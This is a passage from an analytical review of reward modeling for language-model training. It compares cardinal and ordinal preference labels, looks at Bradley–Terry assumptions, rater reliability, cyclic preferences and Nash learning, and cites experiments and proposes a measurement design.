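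The second experiment simulated human judgments with a reward model, whose scores counted as the truth. Cardinal DPO learned from the exact difference between two scores, while DPO learned only from which score was higher. Each method trained a 7-billion-parameter language model. Cardinal DPO ended with a 50% higher average reward, and did better after 2,000 steps than DPO after 14,000. The two methods were about equal on pairs with similar scores, and cardinal DPO's advantage grew as the scores moved further apart.

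Whitfill and Slocum infer that cardinal labels would be worth collecting even if a developer could afford only a tenth as many of them as ordinal labels. That holds for perfect labels, but human raters make errors. The simulation also removed all randomness from the choices, and with it the disagreement between people that Bradley–Terry training uses to learn the size of a gap. Adding random error and a nonlinear use of the number scale to the simulated labels would show how inaccurate cardinal labels can be before they lose their advantage.

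In the third experiment, the same training used the real prices.

| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favored the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, rated the importance of each difference and sorted the pairs into substance and style. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that cardinal DPO focuses on the improvements that matter, while DPO wastes effort on style. The results are in the direction they describe, but both methods did worse than chance on substance. The style percentages match six out of nine and five out of nine, so they may come from very few pairs.

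The results also depend heavily on β, the constant that sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With β at 0.01 instead of 0.1, DPO favored the preferred response 50% of the time and cardinal DPO 65%. At 0.25, both did so 34% of the time. Cardinal DPO scored higher than DPO on the two weighted measures at all three settings, but the choice of β affected the results more than the kind of label did.

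The Arena-Hard result is more interesting because it doesn't depend on the labelers' prices. If the test had its original 500 prompts, the two win rates are about 19 and 30 wins. That difference is about one and a half standard errors if the two sets of results are independent, so it could well be due to chance. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, the methods scored within half a point of each other.

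### Ratings and preferences on the same responses

A cheaper way to measure the strength of a preference is to rate each response alone and subtract the scores. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), people scored responses from 1 to 7, and separately chose between pairs of the same responses or called them equal. In 58% of 500 comparisons, the choice didn't match the order of the scores.

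The mismatch rate between scores and direct comparisons can sound worse than it is, because it includes cases where one gives a tie and the other a preference. Two responses that both score 6 count as a mismatch whenever somebody slightly prefers one of them. Bansal and colleagues found that the mismatches were mostly between responses that people considered close. People also disagreed with each other. A fourth person's choice matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when just one side called a tie.

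The evaluation format also affected which reward model seemed better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of several responses. When people evaluated the results by choosing between responses, those picked with the choice-trained model beat the original language model's by 11.2 points, and those picked with the score-trained model by 5.3. When people scored the responses instead, the leads were 4 points for the choice-trained model and 5 for the score-trained one.

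For HelpSteer2-Preference, the same raters scored both responses and then stated a preference, so the scores and preferences can be compared more closely. The difference in helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the stated strength of preference. When the two scores were equal, the raters still agreed on a preference in 45.5% of cases, so a direct comparison picks up differences that a 5-point scale misses.

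Raters at first agreed only moderately on the strengths, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.489 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Wang, Bukharin and colleagues kept the three most similar answers for each pair and dropped the pair if even those were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Leaving out pairs with an average near zero raised it to 0.878. These higher figures measure agreement in the cleaned data, not among all the original answers. If five people answer −3, −2, 2, 2 and 3, the rule keeps the last three and records "better", with no sign that two people strongly disagreed.

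They then trained reward models from a language model with 70 billion parameters and tested them on RewardBench.

| Loss | Trained on preferences only | Trained first on helpfulness scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

A model trained only on helpfulness scores, with squared error, reached 93.0, about the same as the best model trained only on preferences. The format of the labels therefore mattered little, and using both formats helped slightly. The margin loss, which treats preference strengths most literally as distances, improved on the ordinary loss only when the model had already trained on scores. Language models trained directly with DPO versions of the three losses had Arena-Hard win rates of 52.8%, 52.6% and 52.9%.

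Scaling may help because stronger preferences are more reliable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten people repeated their judgments after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The study tested models only on "much better" judgments because the "slightly better" ones were too unreliable. Giving weak preferences less weight is a good idea even if a strength of 3 isn't three times a strength of 1.

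Newer comparisons haven't produced a clear winner. Afsharrad and colleagues trained three smaller models on each of the two Nvidia datasets. Scaling beat the margin loss in five of the six cases on RewardBench, but lost to it in four of the six on RM-Bench, a harder test. Ordinal regression with symmetric cut-offs had the highest average in 7 of the 12 comparisons, but tied for last in one of the others, on RewardBench.

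On 448 new pairs, the reward model predicted the raters' exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Elsewhere the paper gives these figures as about 55% and 85%. If these pairs have the same mix of labels as the full dataset, always predicting a tie would score about 22% and 55%. So the model had learned something about strength, though not much.

Compared with ordinary Bradley–Terry training, ordinal regression reduced the number of mistakes on RewardBench from 433 to 282. It also reduced the average margin by which the wrong response outscored the right one from 3.83 to 0.50, but this drop is hard to interpret because the penalty on large cut-offs can shrink all the scores. Dividing each margin by the model's typical gap between scores would show how much of the drop comes from this shrinkage.

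Most of these benchmarks only check which response gets the higher score, so a reward model could get every pair right and still give correcting a spelling mistake the same value as correcting a medical one. Kaufmann and colleagues propose measuring the correlation between the true and predicted sizes of the difference in value between two responses, ignoring which response is better. This worked in their simulations, where they knew the true values. To use it with human preferences, researchers first have to establish that the sizes people state are reliable.

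### A design for measuring reliability

One experiment could test whether people give the same numbers when asked again, whether those numbers are consistent across pairs, and whether they hold when the reference item changes. It would need 30 prompts with three responses each, giving three pairs per prompt. It would also need 60 raters who each judge 10 of the prompts, so that each prompt has 20 raters and each rater judges 30 pairs.

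The reference is the improvement from one response to a better one on a different prompt, and it is assigned a value of 100. There are three references, for example fixing a typo, adding a missing step to a recipe and correcting a dangerous dose. For each pair of responses, raters first say which is better and then how large the improvement is compared with the reference. They work in four weekly sessions with one reference per session, so one reference is repeated, and the order varies between raters. Half of the raters could see the references labeled 10 instead of 100, which would separate the effect of the number from the effect of the item.

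*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) provides a small precedent for the repeated items. Raters judged how similar two responses were, and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. They gave exactly the same overall rating in 16 of 24 cases. The study also included pairs of identical responses to catch careless raters, and 46 of 48 judgments of those pairs were correct. The new experiment includes two such pairs per session, for which the correct answer is zero, bringing the total to 128 judgments per rater.

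The closed triples test whether a rater's values are additive. If a rater values the step from A to B at 40 and the step from B to C at 90, the step from A to C should be worth 130, because a reward model with one score per response can't represent any other value. The next table gives the answers of four imaginary raters who perceive these values, first against a medium reference and then against one a quarter as valuable. Each set of answers is in the order A to B, B to C, A to C.

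| Rater | Medium reference | Small reference | Do the steps add up? | Does only the unit change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 40, 90, 130 | 160, 360, 520 | yes | yes |
| Doubles every number | 80, 180, 260 | 320, 720, 1040 | yes | yes |
| Takes square roots of ratios | 63, 95, 114 | 126, 190, 228 | no | yes |
| Moves a third of the way to 100 | 60, 93, 120 | 140, 273, 380 | no | no |

Checking whether distances add up catches the square-root rater, who gives 63 and 95 for two distances but 114, rather than 158, for their total. Neither a test of cardinal consistency nor the model fitted to the distances from Milan would catch this rater. Changing the reference identifies the last rater, whose answers stay close to whatever number the reference has.

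Answers will also contain random error, which the repeated session measures. The analyst takes the logarithm of each answer (counting zeros separately) and subtracts the rater's average for the session, which removes the unit. If two sessions with different references then differ no more than two sessions with the same reference, the reference changed only the unit. If repeated answers typically vary by a factor of 1.65, or 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, averaging 20 raters reduces the error to about 12%, provided their errors are independent, but it won't reduce a distortion that most of the raters share.

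The last step is to test whether the numbers improve a reward model. The experimenter trains one model on the raters' choices and another on their numbers, using the same pairs. New raters, who have never given numerical judgments, then choose between packages of improvements, such as one corrected dose or three better jokes. Both models predict these choices by adding up their score gaps for the improvements in each package, so the comparison favors neither kind of label.

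## What the findings mean for Bradley–Terry reward models

The Bradley–Terry model uses the same algebra as the AHP, but for choices rather than stated ratios. If a response with reward r has strength w = exp(r), the probability of picking A over B is w_A/(w_A + w_B), so the odds are w_A/w_B. A consistent AHP table has this same ratio in the cell for A and B, so choice odds must multiply as AHP ratios do. If raters pick A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time, the odds are 3:1 for each pair, and under the model the odds for A over C must be 9:1, a probability of 90%. If raters pick A over C only 75% of the time, the odds form the 3, 3, 3 table, and no set of scores can reproduce them.

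A rater who calls A "three times as good" as B won't necessarily pick A three times out of four. Someone comparing a 12 cm line with a 10 cm line would put the ratio at about 1.2 but pick the longer line nearly every time. The odds of picking one item over another depend on how easily people can tell them apart and how much they agree, so choices and stated ratios can give very different strengths for the same items.

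The multiplication rule is also hard to test. Suppose 100 raters judge each pair, and 75 pick A over B and 75 pick B over C. The model predicts that 90 will pick A over C, but a shortfall would be significant at the 5% level only if about 80 or fewer did. Most preference datasets have only one choice per pair.

### The assumptions behind the formula

A Bradley–Terry reward model makes three assumptions that can fail separately: each response has a single score, a logistic curve links score gaps to choice probabilities, and the frequency of a choice measures the strength of the preference.

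*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the Bradley–Terry formula from a description of how raters choose. Each response has a fixed true score, but each rater sees it with a personal bias and picks the response that looks better. If the difference between a rater's biases on the two responses follows a logistic distribution, with the same spread for every prompt and pair of responses, the result is the Bradley–Terry model. A normal distribution instead gives an older model by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone.

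The exact curve matters little for moderate preferences. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C equally often, Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats C 90% of the time, and Thurstone's model predicts 91%. If both rates are 90%, the predictions are 98.8% and 99.5%. Telling the two models apart would take a great many repeated choices.

The assumption that biases are equally spread matters much more. Suppose the better of two medical answers and the better of two limericks each beat the alternative by 2 units, but raters' biases about limericks are spread twice as widely because tastes differ. Raters will pick the better medical answer 88% of the time and the better limerick 73% of the time. The reward model will then learn a gap of 2 for the medical answers but only 1 for the limericks. It will fit the choices on both prompts perfectly, so the mistake can't be detected from the data.

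### What each finding counts against

A rater who only chooses between two responses doesn't need a modulus or a weighting function. Distorting large ratios doesn't change which response people prefer, as long as the distortion preserves the order. The effects of reference items and the failures of multiplicativity are therefore a problem for methods that take stated numbers at face value, such as a squared-error loss, but have little effect on binary choices.

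There are some exceptions. In Sprouse's experiments, one kind of ungrammatical sentence rose from sixth to second place when an example of it became the reference. Mellers and Birnbaum also found that context changed perceived values when people compared dots with circles. Keeping a model answer on the screen might affect raters' choices as well as their numbers.

Raters can fail the consistency ratio (CR) check and still fit the Bradley–Terry model, or pass the check and violate the model. Raters who call every clear improvement "three times as good" will produce the 3, 3, 3 table and fail, but they could still pick A over B 75% of the time, B over C 75% and A over C 90%, as the model requires. The cycle in which each item is 1.2 times as good as the next passes with a CR of 0.03, but if a rater repeats those three choices every time, no set of scores fits them.

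Bradley–Terry predicts a fair number of cycles. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the model implies that A beats C 69% of the time. A rater who judges each pair once, with independent errors, will then produce a cycle 22% of the time. Half of these cycles will run from A to B to C and back to A, and half the other way. This equal split is equivalent to the multiplication rule, because the odds around the loop multiply to 1 only if both directions are equally likely. A researcher could therefore test the model by counting cycles in each direction. An excess in one direction would be evidence against the model, but a high total would not.

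A single score per item can't represent a stable cycle of preferences. If raters pick A over B, B over C and C over A 90% of the time each, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are all equal, and the model predicts 50% for every pair. Cardinal judgments don't help, since the AHP would also give the three items equal weights. Whitfill and Slocum's alternative, which trains on prices, explicitly assumes that preferences are transitive.

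The fitted scores also depend on which pairs raters see. In this example, A will score highest if they mostly compare A with B and B with C, but B will if they mostly compare B with C and C with A. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) raises the general problem that a reward model's scores depend on the distribution of responses in its training data. This dependence would disappear if the Bradley–Terry model were correct and the data were unlimited.

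Recurring cycles seem to be rare in individuals' preferences, but group preferences can also contain cycles. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward model can match every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. They also prove that, for a fixed group of three or more raters, the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. They conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences.

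The second proof is less damaging to the Bradley–Terry model than it seems. It assumes that each rater builds a ranking by picking one response after another, with probabilities proportional to the responses' weights. Under that rule, the chance that a rater ranks A above B is w_A/(w_A + w_B), so the Bradley–Terry model describes the whole population exactly. The cycles come from taking majority votes in a small panel, and a model of choice probabilities doesn't need to reproduce them. Three raters who rank three equally good responses at random will produce a majority cycle one time in 18. Ten responses contain 120 sets of three, so three raters ranking ten equally good responses at random would produce about seven cycles on average.

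### The case against inferring strength from choices

The more serious objection is to the assumption that choice frequency measures strength. Whitfill and Slocum give a short proof that no method using only ordinal comparisons can always find the preferred model. Suppose two language models differ on only two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question, and Model 2 writes the better limerick. One developer cares more about the medical question and prefers Model 1 overall, while another cares more about the limerick and prefers Model 2. They agree on which response to each prompt is better, so they produce identical datasets. A training method will return the same model for both datasets, so one developer will get the wrong model, no matter how many more labels of this kind they collect.

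The labels in this proof contain no errors, but Bradley–Terry training estimates the size of a reward gap from errors and disagreements. If people made fewer mistakes when judging improvements they cared more about, the two developers' datasets would differ, and a method could use that difference to tell the developers apart.

Whitfill and Slocum give an example with two pairs of responses. In the first pair, the responses are identical except for an obvious spelling error in one. In the second, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong advice. Raters will pick the better response nearly every time in both pairs. If they do so 99% of the time, Bradley–Terry assigns both improvements a reward gap of 4.6. The medical correction could even get a smaller gap, because some raters won't notice the error. If only 90% choose the accurate answer, the gap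 is 2.2.

This seems to me the strongest argument in the dispute, because even perfect knowledge of the choice probabilities would not answer it. Choice frequencies reflect how visible and uncontroversial an improvement is, which is often related to how important it is, but the two can differ greatly. The willingness-to-pay experiments offer some support, since stated prices predicted labelers' overall preferences between models better than choices did.

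However, the theorem covers only comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't show that people must supply numbers. If we ask the two developers whether they would rather have the medical improvement or the better limerick, they will give different answers, and the question is still ordinal. Whitfill and Slocum themselves derive numerical rewards from a person's ordinal preferences between whole models. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, ranking comparisons by strength is enough to determine a utility function up to its zero and unit. Raters could therefore supply much of the missing information by saying which of two improvements matters more, without a reference item or a modulus.

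### The shape of the payment distribution

Whitfill and Slocum also argue against Bradley–Terry using the distribution of prices in their dataset. They say the model implies a logistic distribution of cardinal values, but the actual prices have a sharper peak and thinner tails.

This confuses the distribution of choices for a given score gap with the distribution of gaps across pairs. The logistic assumption restricts only the choices. The gaps depend on which responses the developer decided to compare. If every pair in a dataset had a gap of exactly 1, a graph of the gaps would be a single spike, but Bradley–Terry would still hold if raters picked the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time.

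The argument would have some force if prices contained the same logistic noise as choices, because adding independent variation to logistic noise can't make its tails thinner. But the paper provides no evidence that the two kinds of noise are the same, and labelers who avoid naming very large amounts would also produce thin tails. A proper test would be to ask many people to choose between the same two responses, repeat this for pairs with different stated values, and check whether the choice probability rises along a logistic curve.

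### When preserving the order is enough

Sun and colleagues reply that many uses of a reward model don't require the size of the gap between two responses. Their criterion, order consistency, requires the reward model to score the truly better of two responses higher. The learned reward is then an increasing function of the true reward, so best-of-N sampling will pick the same response with either.

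The paper proves that a model which agrees closely enough with noisy labels will usually agree with the true order, provided that raters make fewer mistakes when the true gap between two items is larger. The guarantee applies only if the model agrees with more than 85% of the labels. In one of the paper's examples, raters label only 67.5% of pairs correctly, so even a model that ranked every pair correctly would agree with too few labels for the guarantee to apply.

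Order consistency allows simpler training methods. Sun and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers to predict from a single response whether it had won its comparison, and used the output as a reward. They compared these classifiers with Bradley–Terry models in more than 12,000 runs, using other reward models in place of human raters and picking the best of 500 responses. The classifiers generally did better, especially with noisy labels, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. This is good evidence that best-of-N sampling doesn't need the Bradley–Terry formula, at least with simulated raters.

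Order consistency doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the theorem applies when improving the responses to one prompt makes the responses to another worse. Like the labeler who stated square roots, a reward model can rank all the responses correctly and still score the wrong policy higher when there is such a trade-off. The same distortion would change how much more likely the policy formula makes one response than another.

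*GOPO* (2026) takes the ordinal approach further by training the policy only on the ranks of rewards, on the grounds that reward sizes are noisy and poorly calibrated. It modifies GRPO, a common training method in which developers sample several responses to each prompt, subtract the group's average reward from each reward and divide by the standard deviation. GRPO already discards much of the cardinal information. If two responses to a medical question have rewards of 0 and 10, and two limericks have rewards of 0 and 0.1, GRPO turns both pairs into −1 and 1. A developer who paid for careful cardinal judgments and then trained with GRPO would lose most of their information about priorities between prompts.

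### Learning from one comparison per pair

Whitfill and Slocum also object that a single comparison is not enough to estimate how often A would beat B, which is true for an isolated pair. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modeling with Chatbot Arena, which had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of about 130 language models, an average of over 26,000 per model. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, which is far too few to estimate its score separately.

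A neural network scores every response with the same parameters, so it can combine evidence from different pairs. Suppose 1,000 pairs differ mainly in a spelling mistake, each pair has one rater, and the corrected response wins 900 times. The network can learn a gap of about 2.2 between the corrected and misspelled responses, just as a medical researcher can estimate the risk of a heart attack from many patients who each either had one or didn't. Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons and a sufficiently smooth true reward, the learned reward converges to the true one up to an additive constant. The proof assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct, including the equal spread of raters' biases.

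In simulations where they knew the true values, Kaufmann and colleagues found that ordinary Bradley–Terry models learned something about the sizes of the differences between them, even when the simulated choices contained no errors. A network that has to give similar responses similar scores and also get many comparisons right can't space its scores arbitrarily. ResponseRank, which also used simulated response times, matched the Bradley–Terry results with 61–83% of the data.

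The estimates are least reliable when raters are nearly unanimous. Changing a choice probability from 75% to 74% reduces the gap by 0.05, but changing it from 99% to 98% reduces it by 0.70. Sun and colleagues' error bound grows for the same reason, and they recommend comparing responses of fairly similar quality. In cases like the spelling mistake and the dangerous medical advice, the size of the learned gap therefore depends most on the network and its training settings.

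Sharing information between prompts also requires some connection between them. As Kaufmann and colleagues point out, if raters compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data provide no basis for comparing a poem with a program. Sun and colleagues had simulated raters compare responses to different prompts, which improved their reward models, particularly when the responses to each prompt were similar. But those raters already had one scale for all prompts, so the result doesn't show whether people can say if a limerick is better than an answer about data structures. It seems easier for people to say which improvement matters more.

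### Shaping raters to fit a model

Developers can also try to influence how people choose, so that the choices better fit the developers' preference model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a simple driving game. Each move subtracted 1 point, a coin added 1 and reaching the goal added 50. Participants learned these values before choosing between pairs of short paths, so the researchers knew the true rewards.

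The researchers tried to move people toward one of two ways of judging a path. "Partial return" is the points collected along the path, and "regret" measures how far its moves fall short of the best possible ones. A path that picks up a coin while heading away from the goal can have a higher partial return than another path but also higher regret. The models based on these two measures both use a logistic curve to convert the difference between two paths into a choice probability.

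| Change to the task | People per group | Closer to partial return? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the relevant number for each path | 39–43 | yes (p < 0.01) | yes (p < 0.01) |
| Train people to use the model | 10 | yes (p < 0.01) | yes (p < 0.01) |
| Train people, then switch to a different game | 10 | yes (p < 0.01) | no |
| Change only the question | 9 | slightly (p < 0.05) | not significantly |

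Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that regret training didn't carry over to a new game because calculating regret tired people out. In the last experiment, people answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" In a further experiment, where tunnels moved the car to random places, neither new question had a significant effect in the intended direction, and one significantly moved people toward a model it wasn't meant to promote.

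Choices that fit a preference model more closely didn't always produce a better reward function. Training people to use partial return made their choices fit the partial return model, but the rewards learned from those choices performed poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of identifying rewards from partial returns.

The experiments show that how well a preference model describes people's choices depends partly on how developers ask for them, but this is of limited help with text. As the paper notes, the models it compares make the same predictions when people judge a single response rather than a sequence of actions. The interventions also changed what people paid attention to, but not whether the random variation in their choices was the same for every prompt. Nobody can give raters the true rewards for chatbot answers in advance, so a developer who trained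 raters to fit a model couldn't easily tell whether the training had clarified their preferences or replaced them.

### Models that allow cycles

If stable cycles turn out to be common, developers can drop the single score. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, give each response a list of numbers instead. In the simplest version, response i has two numbers, a_i and b_i, and the log-odds of preferring i to j are

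s(i over j) = a_i·b_j − b_i·a_j

If b is 1 for every response, this reduces to a_i − a_j, as in the Bradley–Terry model. To represent a cycle, we can space A, B and C evenly around a circle of radius 1, using each response's two numbers as its coordinates. Then s is 0.87 for A over B, B over C and C over A, so each beats the next 70% of the time. With more numbers per response, the model can represent any table of pairwise preferences.

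The usual alternative is a network that takes both responses as input together and predicts which one people will prefer. It can also represent cycles, but comparing 100 responses with one another means running it on 4,950 pairs, and its prediction may depend on which response comes first. The model by Zhang and colleagues processes each of the 100 responses once, and swapping two responses only reverses the sign of s.

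To test their model, Zhang and colleagues built datasets in which, for example, following instructions beats honesty, honesty beats helpfulness, and helpfulness beats following instructions. Their model predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, compared with 50% to 63% for Bradley–Terry models. A ranking of three items in a cycle can get at most two of the three pairs right, so a single score can't do better than 67%. Because the datasets were built to contain cycles and the test pairs involved responses from the training data, the result shows that the model can represent cyclic preferences, but not how often people have them.

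On RewardBench, the new model raised the average score from 74.9 to 82.3 with a small language model and from 90.6 to 91.9 with a larger one. Ranking a RewardBench pair correctly doesn't require representing a cycle, so the extra flexibility may have helped for other reasons. When Zhang and colleagues used the reward models to train policies, the policies trained with the new model had a higher win rate on AlpacaEval than those trained with Bradley–Terry in all 12 comparisons. But after correcting for response length, Bradley–Terry was ahead in 10 of the 12. In one case, the average response grew from 1,969 to 3,249 tokens (word fragments), so much of the apparent gain may come from longer answers.

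Without a single score for each response, it is also unclear which response is best. Zhang and colleagues average a response's log-odds against other responses from the current policy, so the response's value depends on what else the policy generates. In the circular example, all three responses have the same average against an equal mix of the three, but A has the highest average if the policy mostly generates B.

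Nash learning, proposed by Munos and colleagues, looks for a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time. It treats training as a game between two policies, won by the one whose response people prefer. If one response beats every other, the solution is to write it every time. If preferences form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, the solution is to choose among the responses at random.

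Munos and colleagues illustrate this with three groups of people. The first group prefers B to A, the second prefers A to C, and the third prefers C to B, and each is indifferent about the other pairs. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, a Bradley–Terry reward model gives A the highest score, and a policy trained without a penalty always outputs A. The Nash solution outputs A and B 35% of the time each and C 30% of the time. If the first group grows to slightly over a third, the reward-trained policy switches entirely to B, while the Nash solution changes only a little.

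Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, without ties or a penalty, Nash learning produces a mixture of responses exactly when no response wins a majority against every other. They regard this as a way to preserve minority preferences, which makes sense for matters of taste. It is less attractive when majority preferences form a cycle only by chance in a small panel, because the policy would then vary its answers for no good reason. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) derives a condition on how training converts win probabilities into payoffs. When the condition holds, the Nash solution uses only responses from the smallest group whose members all beat every response outside it.

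Nash learning also optimizes against the worst possible opponent. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that this makes it more pessimistic than reward-based training and that it may not suit improving a language model. The paper instead proposes a method based on a weighted graph of preferences, which also allows cycles.

A more basic problem is that a win rate ignores how much better the winner is. Suppose one policy always writes responses worth 0, and another writes responses worth 3 on 70% of prompts and −10 on the rest. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the second policy wins 67% of comparisons, so Nash learning selects it, although its average reward is −0.9. A catastrophic answer counts as at most one lost comparison. The model by Zhang and colleagues keeps the log-odds, but these still measure how reliably people choose one response over another. A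 developer could not learn from either method that correcting the medical advice matters more than correcting the spelling.
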